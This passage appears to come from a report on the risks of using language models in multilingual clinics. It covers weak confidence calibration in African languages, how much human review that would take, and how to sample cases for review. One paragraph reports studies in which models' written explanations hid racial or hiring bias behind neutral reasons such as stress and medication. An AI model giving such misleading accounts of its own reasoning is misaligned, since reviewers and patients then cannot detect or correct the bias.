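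The most detailed evidence is on African languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open-weight models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English, but only 60% of the time in the African languages. Guessing would give 50%. Models that stated their confidence in words did even worse.

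Grimbly then measured what share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with those where its confidence was highest, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. With perfect confidence scores it would have been 51%, so about half of the shortfall from 100% came from wrong answers and half from confidence scores that didn't separate wrong answers from right ones.

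Adjusting the scores so that "80% confident" means right 80% of the time did not help. This lowers the numbers but leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If a model is right 30% of the time and its confidence score is always 30%, its scores are accurate on average but can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

It is unclear whether the models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages or merely find the questions harder, because confidence was also a poor guide on the hardest English questions. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, more than half of the gap remained, but the models still got more of them wrong in the African languages, so difficulty could still explain part of it. Either way, the models' confidence is a poor guide for a clinic working in these languages. The tests used general exam questions and models with at most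 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better.

### Human review

When a system declines to answer a question, a person has to answer it. At the rate Grimbly found, 92 of every 100 questions in an African language would go to a person, while the model would answer all the English ones. If few of the clinic's staff speak the language, the patients the model serves worst would also have the longest wait for an answer.

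People reviewing the answers that get through can also miss bias or leave it uncorrected. Doctors could overrule the algorithm that used cost in place of illness, but they did little to correct it. A model's written reasoning may not reveal bias either. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the race signal, no explanation mentioned race, and one attributed the changed answer to the patient's stress and medication. Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring, where the written explanations for models' biased decisions contained only neutral reasons.

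A reviewer therefore needs the patient's own message or recording and must understand its language. The American rule requiring qualified translators to check some machine translations is based on the same reasoning.

Which cases people review also matters. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them from a group whose idioms the model misreads, and the model is confidently wrong about 20 of those 100. Staff have time to check 100 messages. If they check the 100 with the lowest confidence, they may find none of the 20 errors. If they instead spend half their time on a random sample of 50 messages from that group, they should find about 10 errors and learn that the model misreads about one in five of the group's messages.
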